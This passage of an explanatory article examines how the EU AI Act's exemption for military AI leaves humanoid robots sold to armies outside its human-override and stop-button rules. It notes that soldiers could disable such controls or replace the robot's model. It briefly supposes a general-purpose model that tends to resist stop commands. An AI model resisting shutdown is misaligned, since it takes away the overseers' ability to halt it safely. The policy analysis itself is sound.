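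Humanoids make such promises harder to keep than robot dogs do. A robot dog needs a mounting to carry a gun, and its maker can refuse to supply one, but a humanoid might only need to be handed a rifle. The maker could train the humanoid's model to refuse to use weapons, but an army could replace the software.

### The military exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has strong rules on human override. People must be able to intervene in a high-risk system or use a stop button or similar control to halt it in a safe state. National authorities can enforce these rules, and companies that break them can face heavy fines.

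However, the act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, with or without modification. EU countries have kept responsibility for national security, and a rule written for offices and factories might work badly on a battlefield. A humanoid built only for an army is therefore exempt from the act's requirements, even if it has the same body and AI model as one used in a warehouse.

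A manufacturer that sells the same humanoid to warehouses and armies must still meet the act's requirements for the civilian product. An army could therefore buy a robot that comes with a stop button, documentation and test records. But once the army uses it only for military purposes, the act would not prevent soldiers from disabling the stop button or replacing the AI model.

The company behind a general-purpose model also keeps its duties under the act if it offers the model on the European market. The most capable models are subject to rules on severe risks, including loss of control, which the European Commission can enforce. Assessing these risks might reveal a tendency to resist stop commands before any army installed the model. But the company might assess the model as a chatbot or a coding assistant, and would not have to test it in an armed robot inside a building.

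A European army that adapted a civilian humanoid robot for war would still have to follow international humanitarian law. If its country were a party to Additional Protocol I, it would also have to review the robot as a weapon. But the army would carry out that review itself, and no EU market inspector could demand to see the tests.
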